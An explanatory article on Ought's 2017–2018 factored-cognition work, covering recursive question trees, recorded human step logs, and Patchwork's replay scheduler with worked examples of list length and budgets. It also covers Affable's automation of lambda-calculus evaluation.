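# Recording, replaying and automating human steps in recursive question-answering trees

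## Question trees and the human steps they record (2017–2018)

A question tree divides the work of answering a hard question among many people. One person receives the main question, called the root, and may write smaller questions whose answers would help. Each subquestion goes to a different person, who can ask smaller questions in turn. Answers go back to whoever asked, until the first person knows enough to answer the root question. The tree consists of the root question, all the subquestions beneath it and all their answers, and nobody working on it needs to see more than a small part.

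Question trees can record the steps between a question and its answer, most of which an observer cannot see when someone thinks a problem through in the ordinary way. Each person in the tree works on a screen, and software can store what the screen showed and what the person did next. These pairs form a step log. An operator can reuse a stored action when the same screen comes up again, which is called replay, or train a model to predict what a person would do on a screen, even one that has never come up before, which is called step imitation. In both cases a machine takes steps that people used to take, and the result may no longer do what those people meant.

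Much of the early work on such records came from Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco that wanted to use machine learning to help people think. In its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), Ought described its main project, Factored Cognition, as exploring whether difficult questions can be answered through many small contributions from people "who don't know the big picture". The interest in recording small steps predates the project's question trees and goes back to a proposal about chatbots.

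### Predicting the next step instead of the next sentence

In *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, Andreas Stuhlmüller (2017) began by criticizing how researchers trained dialogue systems. Roughly speaking, every method trained a system to predict the next sentence from the transcript so far. That can work for booking a restaurant table, but it works badly when the user wants advice on something difficult, because a good adviser may weigh considerations, look up a definition or do a calculation between one sentence and the next. The transcript contains none of this work, so a learner has to reconstruct it from its effects. Stuhlmüller called this "remote supervision".

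The proposed remedy, DALCA (Dialog Automation by Learning Cognitive Actions), puts the intermediate work in writing. The system keeps a workspace, which is a readable outline of notes on the user, points to consider and things to raise later. A trained predictor f then runs in a loop:

1. Start with an empty workspace.
2. Give the current workspace to f, which returns a single action: add, edit, move or delete a note, or WAIT.
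3. If the action is WAIT, pause until the workspace changes. Otherwise carry out the action.
4. Go back to step 2.

In DALCA, messages to the user are one kind of note. A note addressed to "@alice" goes to Alice as a message, and her reply appears beneath it in the outline. Alice never sees most of the notes. If the workspace held only messages to and from her, DALCA would be an ordinary chatbot.

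An ordinary chatbot has to produce something whenever the user writes. In DALCA, f can act while the user is silent, and the WAIT action lets it hold back and leave the next move to the user, a human helper or a special-purpose tool. A helper edits the same outline and can correct one note without having to write the whole reply. WAIT lets the system abstain, but the system also needs a way to judge when to do so. Stuhlmüller conceded that dialogue systems generally could not tell whether their own proposals were any good, and mostly set that problem aside.

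The training data therefore change from (transcript, next sentence) to (workspace, next action). Each example consists of the outline at a given moment and the single edit that somebody made to it. Stuhlmüller expected this to be somewhat easier to learn but still very hard. Unlike recorded conversations, which were plentiful, recorded workspaces did not exist.

Ought's *Dialog Markets* proposed that users pledge money towards their questions and that a market share it among the people and programs that made helpful edits. The edits would also serve as training data. Evaluating every small edit could easily cost more than the edit itself, so Ought proposed to evaluate a few in great depth and have a model estimate the value of the rest.

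In its market plan, Ought expected the same contributor to make several edits in a row to one workspace, because becoming familiar with a new dialogue takes effort. A contributor making a fifth edit remembers the thinking behind the first four, but the recorded pair (workspace, next action) contains only the outline and the fifth edit. Ought's 2018 design closes much of this gap.

### The parts of the system

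In March 2018 Ought published a review of ways to get more out of limited human effort, most of them due to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for a short task. It then considers procedures f(x, n) that solve a task x with at most n calls to H. The simplest passes the task straight on:

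f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only problems that one person can solve in 15 minutes. A second procedure makes the n calls one after another, and each worker passes a partial answer and some notes to the next. A third produces a question tree by letting each worker call other workers, who can call more, up to the overall limit.

Each question in the tree has its own *workspace*. In the simplest version, a workspace has three fields: the question, a body that collects subquestions, their answers and any notes, and a reply that stays empty until H sends one. A *context* is an unchangeable snapshot of a workspace, showing exactly what a person can see when choosing the next action. Each change to the workspace produces a new context. An *action* is one recorded step taken in a context, such as asking a subquestion, revealing some data or replying. Ought wanted to cap the visible part of a workspace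 at a fixed size, whatever its format, which would make the number of possible contexts finite.

The *human policy*, also written H, is the person treated as a function that takes a context and returns an action. The function has no memory. The rest of the machinery is a *transition function* T, which takes a context and an action and returns a set of new contexts. Suppose a person in context c asks the subquestion q. T then returns two contexts: the parent's context with a reference to q added, and a fresh one for q itself. Together the two functions make an evaluator, which turns one context into several:

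E(c) = T(c, H(c))

Applying E to the root context, and then to the resulting contexts, grows the tree. T is ordinary code, so all the judgement in the system comes from H. Someone who has T, the root context and a complete log of what H did in each context can therefore reconstruct the entire run.

Each workspace has a *budget*, a limit on the work it may use, which keeps the tree from growing forever. A person who asks a subquestion decides how much of the budget to allot to it. When the answer comes back, the system deducts only what the subquestion actually used. For example, a person with a budget of 20 calls might allot 5 to a subquestion that uses only 2, leaving 18.

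### A multiplication and its log

The taxonomy uses the example "What is 351 * 5019?", which is easy to check, though in practice a calculator could answer it. The person at the root asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1505700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250950. They then ask for the sum of these two numbers and 5019, and reply with the result, 1761669.

Ought shows the workspace at successive moments and leaves the log implicit. If the person waits for each answer before taking the next step, the root workspace leaves four pairs:

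| Context: what the person sees | Action |
|---|---|
| Question: 351 × 5019. Body: empty. | Ask "What is 300 * 5019?" |
| The same question. Body: 300 × 5019 = 1505700. | Ask "What is 50 * 5019?" |
| The same question. Body: 300 × 5019 = 1505700; 50 × 5019 = 250950. | Ask "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?" |
| The same question. Body: all three subquestions with their answers. | Reply "1761669" |

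Each subquestion has its own workspace and adds its own pairs to the log. The person who receives 300 × 5019 might answer immediately, which adds one pair, or might first ask for 3 × 5019, which adds at least two. If the final answer had been wrong, a reader could have used the log to find the step where the error occurred.

The log is still incomplete, even for arithmetic. The third row contains the number 5019 but doesn't show that the person got it by working out 1 × 5019 without asking anyone. The plan to split 351 into 300, 50 and 1 isn't written down either. A reader can easily infer the plan here, but this is a much smaller case of the inference from effects that Stuhlmüller objected to in transcripts. Finer steps reduce how much a reader has to infer but can't eliminate it, since a person still has to think to choose even a very small step.

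If people could pass information only as text, nobody could use a tree to sort a list of a million items, because nobody could read the whole list. *Pointers* address this problem by letting a person pass on a reference to data without reading the data. A pointer is locked while the data are hidden and unlocked once someone reveals them. In Ought's notation, the first person writes "What is [300] * [5019]?" and the next person sees only "What is #1 * #2?" That person can include #1 in another question, such as whether it equals 1, or can view #2 and find 5019. A person can pass on a whole book in the same way, as a chain in which each view reveals one sentence and a pointer to the rest.

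Viewing is itself an action, so the log records what a person had looked at by the time of each step as well as what the person did. A step taken while a pointer was locked cannot have depended on the data behind that pointer, and Ought hoped to use this when reusing recorded steps.

Recursion and pointers together make the system computationally universal, meaning that it can in principle run any program. Ought argues this by having each worker carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, while looking only at the current position on its tape. So if a question tree with an ample budget can't answer a question, it is because the people in it, each working on a small piece, haven't found a way to break the question down that works, not because the machinery is too limited. Finding such a way is the harder part of the problem, and universality doesn't make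 it easier.

### Why each person sees so little

Treating a person as a function of the context is accurate only if nothing else affects what the person does, but other things usually do. Someone who has spent two hours on a question has hunches, memories of dead ends and a sense of where the work is heading. These influence the person's next step, but the log contains only the step and what was on the screen. A model trained on such pairs would have to predict actions that depend partly on information missing from its inputs.

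Ought's answer was to isolate the workspaces and keep the time short, so that workers don't build up knowledge that the log doesn't record. Each workspace goes to a different person, who sees only the question, the answers to its subquestions and any notes, and works for about 15 minutes. A worker who wants a successor to know something has to write it in the workspace, where the log will include it.

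Subquestions make this awkward, because answering them can take hours. If the asker's clock keeps running, the whole subtree has to finish within 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If the clock stops and the same person comes back later, that person has had hours to think. The asker could instead write a small program in advance to combine the answers, but that restricts what anyone can do with them. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to a new worker once the answer arrives. Four different people could then write the four rows of the table. The third would find two finished products and have to notice that one more 5019 was still missing. Ought accepted this loss of context provided that workers can leave notes.

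The loss is greater if workers may delete or overwrite text, because a single person would remember what used to be there, while a successor sees only the latest version. Ought suggested giving each worker 15 minutes for a single action, instead of trying to imitate one person who thinks for 15 minutes and takes several actions. This changes H from a person who answers a question to a person who takes one step, and the log records that step.

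Isolation removes only the state that people build up during the work, not the schooling, habits and reading of the instructions that they bring to it. Ought acknowledged that real workers differ in background knowledge, motivation and ability, but treated them as one H to keep the problem simple. Two people who see the first context in the table might well split 351 differently, one into 300, 50 and 1, the other into 350 and 1. The log would then hold two actions for the same context, and nothing in the context would explain the difference.

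Question trees also have trouble with thinking that relies largely on accumulated state. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook solves the next problem with concepts that took weeks to form, and nobody can form them in 15 minutes. A question tree would have to spell out all of those concepts in its workspaces. Ought considered such problems particularly hard for its approach and had only a tentative idea of how to begin.

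In July 2018, nobody yet knew how much isolation would hinder people in practice. Ought had run only informal experiments in which one user worked alone in Mosaic, its web app for building question trees. Patchwork, a command-line program designed for several users and for automation, had only recently appeared. A person who builds a whole tree alone remembers the root question throughout, so the Mosaic experiments could not test isolation. Ought planned to test it with about five participants and a manager handing out tasks, to learn how much harder it is to break down a question when nobody sees the whole tree.

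### What the records were for

Ought's stated aim was to capture a way of reasoning that people would endorse. A model trained on the records should choose the actions that people would approve of after deliberation. Ought was not trying to record how people ordinarily think, and its records could hardly have shown that, because people think differently when they must write down each step and see only a fragment of the problem.

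This aim is circular, because the records serve to automate deliberation, and deliberation is also the standard for judging the automated steps. Ought thought the circularity might be useful because people could use the system to judge better as it improved, which could keep the standard a little ahead of the system it was training. In 2018, no experiment supported this hope.

Safety was the reason for this aim. Developers who train a system only on its results can see whether the results are good but have little control over how the system reaches them. In a system made of steps that people endorse, a bad outcome would have to arise through a series of endorsed steps. Ought considered this a better starting point but far from a guarantee, which seems right, since people can approve of every step and still object to where the steps lead. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a later introduction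 to the idea, draws the same contrast between process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps directly, and outcome-based systems, in which they supervise the final results.

Even a perfect step log records only people of ordinary ability doing small tasks. Ought relied on three of Christiano's ideas to turn such records into something more capable.

*HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit in which budgets are unbounded. A person answers a question with the help of a copy of themselves, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build HCH, but it defines fairly precisely the judgement a person would reach with unlimited help of this kind.

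*Amplification* makes an agent more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to a trained model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person chooses the subquestions, a model answers them, and the person then decides on a reply.

*Distillation* trains a fast model to give the answers that a whole question tree would give, without running the tree. Christiano and colleagues discard the breakdown into subquestions after training, and they expect the model to generally reach its answers by a different procedure from the one people used.

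## Patchwork: logging human actions and replaying them (2018)

Replay is the simplest way for a machine to take over a human step, because it involves no learning. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program that Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote in 2018, uses replay. In July of that year, Ought described the program as groundwork for the next version of the Mosaic web app.

Paul Christiano had used the same trick in *alba*, an earlier code sketch of a scheme for training AI systems safely. Its "Memoizer" stores what a person does and consults the person only in a novel situation. Christiano added that this version of the scheme would actually run, "but good luck getting it to do anything". Patchwork is a more careful attempt at the question-answering part, with explicit rules for what a person sees, where data is stored and who acts next.

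### The screen and the four commands

A user starts by typing a root question. From then on Patchwork shows one context after another, and the user responds to each with a typed command. A context can have four fields:

- a pointer to the predecessor, which is an earlier version of the same workspace
- the question
- a scratchpad for notes and intermediate results
- the subquestions so far, each with a pointer to its answer and a pointer to the workspace that produced the answer

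The question, the scratchpad and the wording of the subquestions are visible from the start, but the answers and the workspaces that produced them are locked. A locked pointer appears as a dollar sign followed by an identifier. For example, `$12` is a piece of hidden data, `$a1` is the answer to the first subquestion and `$w1` is the workspace that produced it. An unlocked pointer appears in square brackets with its content, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`.

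| Command | What the user adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `ask` | A subquestion | Adds the subquestion to the workspace and opens a new workspace for it |
| `scratch` | New notes | Replaces the whole scratchpad |
| `unlock` | A pointer, typed as it appears on the screen | Makes a successor context that shows the data |
| `reply` | An answer | Answers the question |

The `scratch` command resembles the destructive editing that Ought had worried about, but the earlier version of the workspace still exists. A worker can unlock that version through the predecessor field and read the old notes, but will only think to do so if they suspect that something useful has disappeared.

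Patchwork also uses lazy evaluation, which means it delays work until someone needs the result. A user can pass `$a1`, the answer to the first subquestion, to a new subquestion before anyone has answered the first. Only `unlock` causes a wait, by putting the successor context on hold until the data are ready.

The multiplication of 351 by 5019 shows the difference this makes. In the earlier version, the person at the root read each product before taking the next step. Suppose instead that the question arrives as "What is 351 * `$1`?", with 5019 behind the pointer. The person can type four commands in a row:

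```
ask What is 300 * $1?
ask What is 50 * $1?
ask What is $a1 + $a2 + $1?
reply $a3
```

This person never learns the second number or either product. Other people have to unlock the numbers to do the arithmetic, and they can work on the two products at the same time. The same four commands would also work unchanged for 351 times any other number, which is why locked pointers are so useful for replay.

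Lazy evaluation might also save human work, because nobody would have to produce answers that are never needed. Ought suggested delaying subquestions until the final answer required them, and then answering them only in as much detail as the reader of the final answer wanted.

### The datastore

A datastore holds all of these pieces of text. Ought compared it to a web server, with pieces of hypertext as the pages and pointers as the links between them. Every piece has an address, essentially a unique identifier. The store is "content-addressed", which means that inserting text it already holds returns the address of the original instead of creating a second copy.

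Lazy evaluation needs addresses for data that do not exist yet. When a person asks a subquestion, Patchwork must immediately give the answer an address so that the person can pass it around. The datastore stores this address as a *promise* and records which contexts are waiting for it. A reply fulfils the promise and lets those contexts continue.

Suppose a promised reply turns out to be "3", and the datastore already has a "3" under another address. Several workspaces may already contain pointers to the promised address, so the datastore can't drop it. Instead, it records the promised address as an *alias* that redirects to the original "3".

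Patchwork treats two pieces of hypertext as equal if they print as the same string after it replaces every alias with the original, or canonical, address. Two questions that both look like "What is 1 + `$1`?" are therefore unequal if their pointers lead to different numbers.

### When two contexts count as the same

The test for replay has to be looser than that. Ought argued in its taxonomy that a system can reuse a person's action for every value that a locked pointer might hide, since hidden data can't have affected what the person did. Two contexts count as the same for this purpose when their fields show the same text and the same pointers are locked and unlocked in the same places.

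One of Patchwork's two ways of avoiding repetition is deduplication, which applies to data that are identical throughout, including whatever their pointers lead to. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, b, c) end in the same two items, so the datastore needs only one copy of that ending. This saves storage and makes comparisons easy, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions people have to make.

Replay relieves people of decisions, and it works even when the data differ. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) have no items in common, but a person who is asked "What is the length of `$1`?" sees the same screen for both. Identical data can also produce different contexts. The same workspace needs separate actions depending on whether `$1` is locked or unlocked, because the person knows more when it is unlocked.

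Matching by appearance depends on exact wording, so the actions a person takes to answer "How long is `$1`?" can't be replayed for "What is the length of `$1`?", even though the two questions mean the same thing.

### The scheduler and the replay procedure

Typing a command in Patchwork creates an action, which has no effect until the scheduler executes it. Executing the action updates the datastore and produces new contexts. The scheduler controls when each action is executed, and which context each user sees and when. Because every context and action passes through the scheduler, it can store each context with the action taken there and repeat that action automatically when the same context reappears.

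Using the transition function T, which turns a context and an action into new contexts, the procedure looks like this:

```
memory = empty table            # visible context -> action
waiting = {root context}

while the root question has no reply:
    c = a context in waiting whose unlocked data are ready
    remove c from waiting

    if memory has an entry that looks the same as c:
        a = the stored action   # replay
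    else:
        a = the action a person chooses on seeing c
        store (c, a) in memory  # record

    add the contexts in T(c, a) to waiting
```

The sketch leaves out a check against endless loops, which Patchwork also needs. A stored action must refer to pointers by their on-screen labels. If the stored action is "unlock `$1`", replaying it unlocks whatever `$1` stands for in the new context, which may be data that whoever first typed the command never saw.

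Looking an action up is a valid substitute for asking only under an assumption that Ought states openly: H is a pure function from contexts to actions. A pure function always gives the same output for the same input and depends on nothing else. If v(c) is what the screen shows in context c, the scheduler relies on the following rule:

if v(c) = v(c′), then H(c) = H(c′)

The rule requires users to act without remembering earlier screens, because a person who recalls the last ten may act differently on the eleventh. Users also can't act randomly or change their minds. When there are several users, the rule assumes they would all act the same way, since the scheduler may replay one person's action where it would otherwise have asked another. In a May talk, Ought (2018) conceded that this last assumption is "obviously false".

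This assumption is useful even if it is false, because it makes replay very simple. The scheduler does not need to estimate its own confidence. If a context matches a recorded one, it replays the recorded action, and otherwise it sends the context to a person. However, the system cannot detect when the assumption fails. Once the first person has acted in a context, the scheduler reuses that action every time the context recurs and never shows the context to anyone again, so no second person can disagree.

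### Counting the steps for a list

Ought demonstrated replay in Patchwork with the question of whether a list is sorted. Finding the length of a list is even simpler, and a reader can follow every step by hand.

Patchwork can represent a list as nested pairs. Each pair holds a pointer to one item and a pointer to the rest of the list, and the last "rest" is empty. For example, the list (a, b, c) becomes (a, (b, (c, empty))). Someone who unlocks a pointer to a list sees nothing if the list is empty, and otherwise sees two more locked pointers. They have to know already that the second pointer leads, by convention, to the rest of the list, because the screen doesn't show it.

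A sensible person can find the length by asking for the length of the rest and adding one. Starting with an empty memory and the list (a, b, c), the run produces seven different contexts, so a person has to act seven times:

| What the person sees | Action |
|---|---|
| What is the length of `$1`? | unlock `$1` |
| What is the length of `[$1: $2 $3]`? | ask "What is the length of `$3`?" |
| The same, with the subquestion and its locked answer `$a1` | unlock `$a1` |
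| What is the length of `[$1: ]`? | reply "0" |
| The length question with a pair, and `[$a1: 0]` | reply "1" |
| The length question with a pair, and `[$a1: 1]` | reply "2" |
| The length question with a pair, and `[$a1: 2]` | reply "3" |

The first three actions begin the work on the whole list. The subquestion then opens a workspace for (b, c), whose opening screen reads "What is the length of `$1`?", the same as the whole list's. The scheduler already has actions for this screen and the two that follow, so it works through (b, c) and (c) without help until it unlocks the empty list, which nobody has seen before. A person replies "0". As the answers are passed back up, the newly revealed number at each level creates a new context that a person has to handle.

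| List in the workspace | Human actions | Replayed actions |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | 4 | 0 |
| (b, c) | 1 | 3 |
| (c) | 1 | 3 |
| Empty | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

Even on the first run, half of the 14 steps are replays. Any second list of three items needs no human action, because nobody unlocked an item during the first run.

A list of five items takes 22 steps. The scheduler replays 20 of them and stops twice, when the revealed answer is 3 and when it is 4. A person replies "4" and then "5", and from then on the system can find the length of any list of up to five items. A list of 100 items would take 402 steps, 95 of them by a person. With an empty memory, a list of n items requires n + 4 human actions, and each further item in a longer list requires one more.

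Those extra actions are the least interesting part of the task. A person has to work out how to take a list apart only once, but somebody has to add one to every number that hasn't come up before. This is because the scheduler holds separate entries for 0, 1 and 2 and can't generalize from them to 3.

In Ought's own outline of the example, the person asks "What is 1 + `#3`?", where `#3` is the still hidden length of the rest of the list, and passes the result on without reading it. Every step of the length question is then reusable for every list. Somebody still has to reveal the new numbers to do the sum, but only in the workspace of the addition question. This is an improvement because other tasks that need to add one can use the same entries.

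Looking at information that a decision doesn't need makes recorded actions harder to reuse in this system. Suppose the person also unlocks the first item of each list before going on. The item then stays on the screen for the rest of that workspace, and the later actions match only when the same item comes up again. With three different items, the first run takes 17 steps and 12 human actions. A second list of three new items takes another nine human actions, instead of none. All nine repeat decisions that didn't depend on the item, but the scheduler can't rule out that the item mattered, because the person had looked at it.

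People can't answer some questions without looking at the values themselves. To test whether a list is sorted, for example, somebody must compare neighbouring items. If the comparison is a separate subquestion, replay can still handle moving along the list, but a person must compare each new pair of values.

### Endless loops and budgets

Replay removes an unplanned limit on pointless runs. When every step needs a person, such a run ends when people get tired of it. Suppose someone who sees "What is the best answer to `$1`?" asks the same question, word for word, as a subquestion. The new workspace looks exactly like the old one, so the scheduler finds a match and asks the question again. This repeats at the speed of the computer, with no person involved.

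Patchwork contains an explicit check against such loops. Forbidding a screen from appearing twice in the same branch of the tree would also rule out the list example, where "What is the length of `$1`?" appears at every level. The two cases differ behind the pointer, where the list gets shorter but the other question stays the same. A check for exact repetition, even behind pointers, would miss a run in which the data keep changing without progress, such as one where each person adds an item to the list before asking for its length.

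Strictly decreasing budgets would stop all such runs, and Ought expected them to make the special check unnecessary. Patchwork has no budgets, although Ought's taxonomy had already described them. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a plan for a practical system, listed how budgets would work as an open question.

Adding budgets would make replay less effective, because the budget is part of the workspace and contexts that differ only in their budgets would no longer match. Suppose each workspace in the list example shows its starting budget, and the budgets for (a, b, c), (b, c), (c) and the empty list are 20, 19, 18 and 17. No screen in one workspace now matches a screen in another, so the first run takes 14 human actions instead of 7. A five-item list that starts with the same budget of 20 then takes 12 actions instead of 2, even though the budget doesn't affect how anyone finds the length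 of a list.

Ought proposed three remedies:

- **Rounding.** Show each budget only to the nearest power of 10, as Christiano had done in some of his programs. All the budgets in the example would appear as 10, and the counts would return to 7 and 2. The true budget still shrinks underneath, so a loop still ends, though perhaps only after using up everything it had. The price is that people can't plan finely, since they can't tell 15 from 20.
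- **Hiding the budget behind a pointer.** People who don't need the budget leave it locked, and their actions remain reusable. Those who do need it can ask a subquestion, such as what the nearest power of 10 is. Somebody must then look at the exact figure, but the new contexts stay within that small subquestion, much as the new numbers stay within the addition question.
- **Approximate matching.** Replace exact lookup with a more general prediction scheme that treats some contexts as similar enough, even if their budgets differ.

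Hiding the budget fits the design best, because it uses a mechanism that Patchwork already has and leaves the scheduler's rule unchanged. Approximate matching would achieve much more, since it could also connect "How long is `$1`?" with "What is the length of `$1`?", which no treatment of budgets can do. But it gives up the one guarantee that exact replay offers, that somebody chose this action on seeing this screen. Judgments of similarity can be wrong, so the system would also need a way to determine when not to act.

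Ought also wanted to reconsider budgets based on the value of information, so that the effort spent on a question would depend on how much its answer is worth, but it did not develop this idea.

### Failed answers and guesses

People can pass on the answer to a subquestion before it exists, so they may pass on one that never will, because the subquestion makes no sense or its budget runs out. In Ought's example, someone further along receives the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" instead of an ordinary multiplication problem.

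Replay makes this worse in one respect. While the failed answer stays locked, the context looks like any other, and the scheduler keeps replaying actions meant for a good answer. If a stored action unlocks the pointer, the failure appears on the screen as unfamiliar text and a person can deal with it. In the list example, a failure would appear at the next level up, where the scheduler unlocks `$a1`. In the four-command multiplication, the person who wrote the commands would never see the failure.

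As a remedy, Ought considered letting each subquestion lead to two possible successor contexts, one for success and one for failure. The system would create only the more likely one and continue. If the guess turned out to be wrong, it would create the other context and discard the work that depended on the mistake. Computer processors do something similar, called branch prediction, when they guess which way a program will go instead of waiting to find out.

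This speculative execution could apply to more than success and failure. If the answers to a question usually have the form "The answer is `#1`", the system could assume that form before the answer arrives and fill in the pointer later. It could also guess the content of a locked pointer and correct itself if the guess was wrong. This would reduce the time people and contexts spend waiting.

Some work based on a wrong guess could still be reused. Suppose a person acts on a screen that shows a guessed answer of 6, and the real answer is 7. The system must discard what followed in this run, but the recorded pair is still valid because it shows what H does on seeing a 6. If a 6 really turns up later, the scheduler can use the stored action. This follows from the pure-function assumption, under which H's action doesn't depend on why a screen appeared.

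A system that predicts an entire answer instead of its general form is close to distillation. Ought asked whether speculation and distillation could share the same technology, but had no answer in 2018.

### Correcting a question and working with others

Patchwork never changes a context after creating it, so a person can't edit a question they have already asked. This is inconvenient when the question has set off a large tree of work and the person then realises it should have been worded differently, because they have to ask a new one.

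Ought suggested including the earlier work in the new question. Someone could ask for the answer to `$q2`, given that the earlier question `$q1` had led to computation `$c1`. The people who receive the new question could open `$c1` and use what they need. Ought singled out two common cases: asking the same question again with a larger budget, and asking it about a slightly different object.

Exact replay already handles part of the second case. If someone changes one item in a list and asks for the list's length again, every screen is the same as before, so no one has to redo any steps. Replay also works well when the change is in a part of the data that most people never looked at. It works poorly when someone corrects the wording of a question, because the wording is always visible and changing even one word makes every screen that shows it new.

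Ought was prepared to reconsider real edits if re-asking proved too clumsy. In the version its taxonomy had sketched, all workspaces would stay open, and a change to one would mark those that depend on it as stale, so that somebody would look at them again. But editing free-form text allows many more actions, and *Networks of Workspaces* conceded that these are harder to automate than operations on fixed slots. Ought was inclined to set this concern aside and first build something that worked well for people.

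Asking again doesn't fix a bad entry in the scheduler's memory. If a person had replied "3" on seeing `[$a1: 1]`, the system would give that reply for every list of two items and pass the error on to all longer lists. Christiano's programs offered two blunt tools for undoing errors. In *alba*, a single database command deletes everything the system has memorized. In *dwimmer*, an earlier interpreter, a `replace` command changes one recorded output and removes all the inputs and outputs after it.

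Supporting several users at once would raise further problems. Patchwork has a rudimentary notion of user sessions, which Ought called "hacky" and did not expect to keep in a real multi-user interface. Ought hadn't decided, for instance, what should happen when a user enters a root question that the system is already working on for someone else. Two people might also receive the same new context at the same time and choose different actions, but the memory can store only one action per context.

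The Mosaic web app made more progress on sharing work. Ought (2018) reported that by December 2018 Mosaic had an automatic scheduler, which kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the root questions and made sure subquestions were finished before their parents. The scheduler replaced the human manager in Ought's earlier plan, because assigning tasks by hand had been harder than expected. Mosaic also had time budgets. A visible budget in seconds would rarely match a stored one exactly.

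But Mosaic had no automation. In July, Ought had planned to wait for a web app with replay before running extensive experiments, but by December it was running them without replay. Work on replay continued separately in Affable, a successor to Patchwork. The assumption that different people can stand in for one H was therefore not tested where it matters most, in a shared tree where one person's recorded actions take the place of another's.

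### The unlock actions that the workspaces do not show

The people working in a tree may want to know how an answer was produced, because steps that each look reasonable can together lead to a fault. Ought uses the term *reflection* for letting people examine the tree from inside. With reflection, someone could ask how a computation used its budget, or whether it searched through more than a million possibilities.

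Patchwork supports a weak form of reflection. The pointer `$w1` leads to the workspace behind the first answer, and a person can unlock the pointer, follow the links from there or pass it to someone else. Workspaces don't record actions, so a reader has to infer them by comparing each workspace with the one before it. A new subquestion means someone used `ask`, changed notes mean someone used `scratch`, and an answer means someone replied.

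An `unlock` leaves no such trace, because it changes which pointers are visible in the context but does not change the underlying workspace. In the three-item list example, a reader of the stored workspaces could work out the three `ask` actions and the four replies, but not the seven unlocks, which are half of all the actions.

This removes one of the main benefits of pointers, because only someone who knows when the data were locked can rule out that a step depended on the data. A person inspecting a Patchwork tree can see that a worker recommended a treatment and had a pointer to the patient's file, but not whether the worker opened the file.

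The scheduler stores the unlocks so that it can replay them. It keeps one entry for each distinct context, meaning what the screen showed. These entries form a table of what H does, whereas the workspaces are a history of what happened to particular data. An outsider with the full table and the root question could rerun the tree and recover every unlock, provided that H is a pure function, but the people inside the tree have no command for doing this.

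To fix this, Ought proposed making the history of contexts available through a pointer. Contexts and actions might then have to become hypertext, like everything else that people can point to, so that one person could unlock another's screen and see what was on it. In December 2018, Ought still had reflection on its list of features to build. A few months later, rmoehn (2019) announced Jursey in *Factored Cognition with Reflection*. Jursey is a similar question-answering program that supports reflection, "including time travel".

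## What exact replay can and cannot automate (2018)

Patchwork stored people's actions in a table, where its scheduler could look them up. Such a table is already close to a computer program, because each entry pairs a situation with the action to take. Derek Elkins, a Haskell programmer who joined Ought in November 2018, built Patchwork's successor, Affable, around this similarity.

### Recorded actions as a program

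Affable has a command-line interface much like Patchwork's, but Ought described it as effectively an interpreter for a simple functional language, in which a program consists of functions that turn inputs into outputs. An ordinary interpreter has the whole program before it starts, but when Affable reaches a case that the program doesn't cover, it shows the case to a person, whose action becomes the missing code.

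In this view, the question "What is the length of `$1`?" is a function and the locked pointer is its input. Unlocking the pointer amounts to checking what form the input has. Affable can export the stored actions as Haskell. If people ask for the length of the rest of a list and add one to it without reading it, their actions amount to a short program, which a Haskell programmer would write like this:

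```haskell
length []             = 0
length (first : rest) = 1 + length rest
```

The export makes a step log much easier to check. It collects all the cases of one question in one place, so a reader can spot any that are missing or mishandled. It adds no information about why people acted as they did.

Affable also keeps all its state in an SQL database, which other software can read. Ought expected this to help with diagnosing faults, adding reflection and distillation, and eventually moving to a web app.

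### Two questions that automate every lambda term

Elkins used Affable to check that a finite number of human actions can automate any computation. Ought had already argued that people in a question tree can carry out any program, but they might have to keep acting for as long as the program runs. In the Patchwork run that revealed each list's length, each additional item required another human action.

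The test used the lambda calculus, a model of computation in which everything is a function. The logician Alonzo Church, who supervised Alan Turing's doctorate, devised it before Turing described his machines, as *Lambda Calculus*, an introduction on a Stanford University site, points out. It can express any program that a Turing machine can run, with only three forms of term:

- a variable, such as x
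- an abstraction, λx.t, which is a function that takes an input x and returns t
- an application, t₁ t₂, which applies the function t₁ to the input t₂

For example, λx.x returns its input unchanged, so (λx.x)(λy.y) evaluates to λy.y. Numbers are functions too, and 2 is the function that applies another function twice.

The CEK machine evaluates such terms in small steps. Its name comes from the three parts of its state, which a course page from the University of Maryland explains. The *control* is the term the machine is working on, the *environment* lists what each variable stands for, and the *continuation* is what remains to be done afterwards. The machine evaluates (λx.x)(λy.y) in four steps:

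| Control | Environment | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| (λx.x)(λy.y) | empty | stop |
| λx.x | empty | evaluate the argument λy.y, then stop |
| λy.y | empty | call λx.x, then stop |
| x | x stands for λy.y | stop |
| λy.y | empty | stop |

The machine starts with the function and saves the argument for later. Once it has evaluated both, it calls the function by recording that x stands for λy.y and then evaluating the function's body, which is x. Looking up x gives the result, λy.y. Each stored function keeps the environment in which it was created, so its variables don't change meaning when the machine uses it elsewhere.

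Elkins implemented this machine through question-answering. The root question was "What does [expression] evaluate to?", and Elkins asked it about two terms, (λx.x)(λy.y) and (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z). Affable could then evaluate every other lambda term without a person, including terms that perform exponentiation on numbers written as functions.

A reconstruction of the rules from the Maryland definition shows how so few recordings can be enough. (Elkins's wording may have differed.) Each step answers a request of the form "Run `$1` in environment `$2`, then `$3`". The person unlocks `$1` to see what form it has, and unlocks `$3` only if `$1` is a function:

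| `$1` | `$3` | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Apply `$4` to `$5` | locked | The answer to "Run `$4` in environment `$2`, then [evaluate the argument `$5` in `$2`, then `$3`]" |
| Variable `$4` | locked | Ask what `$4` stands for in `$2`. If it is function `$5` with environment `$6`, the answer to "Run `$5` in environment `$6`, then `$3`" |
| Function with body `$4` | Evaluate the argument `$5` in `$6`, then `$7` | The answer to "Run `$5` in environment `$6`, then [call the function with body `$4` and environment `$2`, then `$7`]" |
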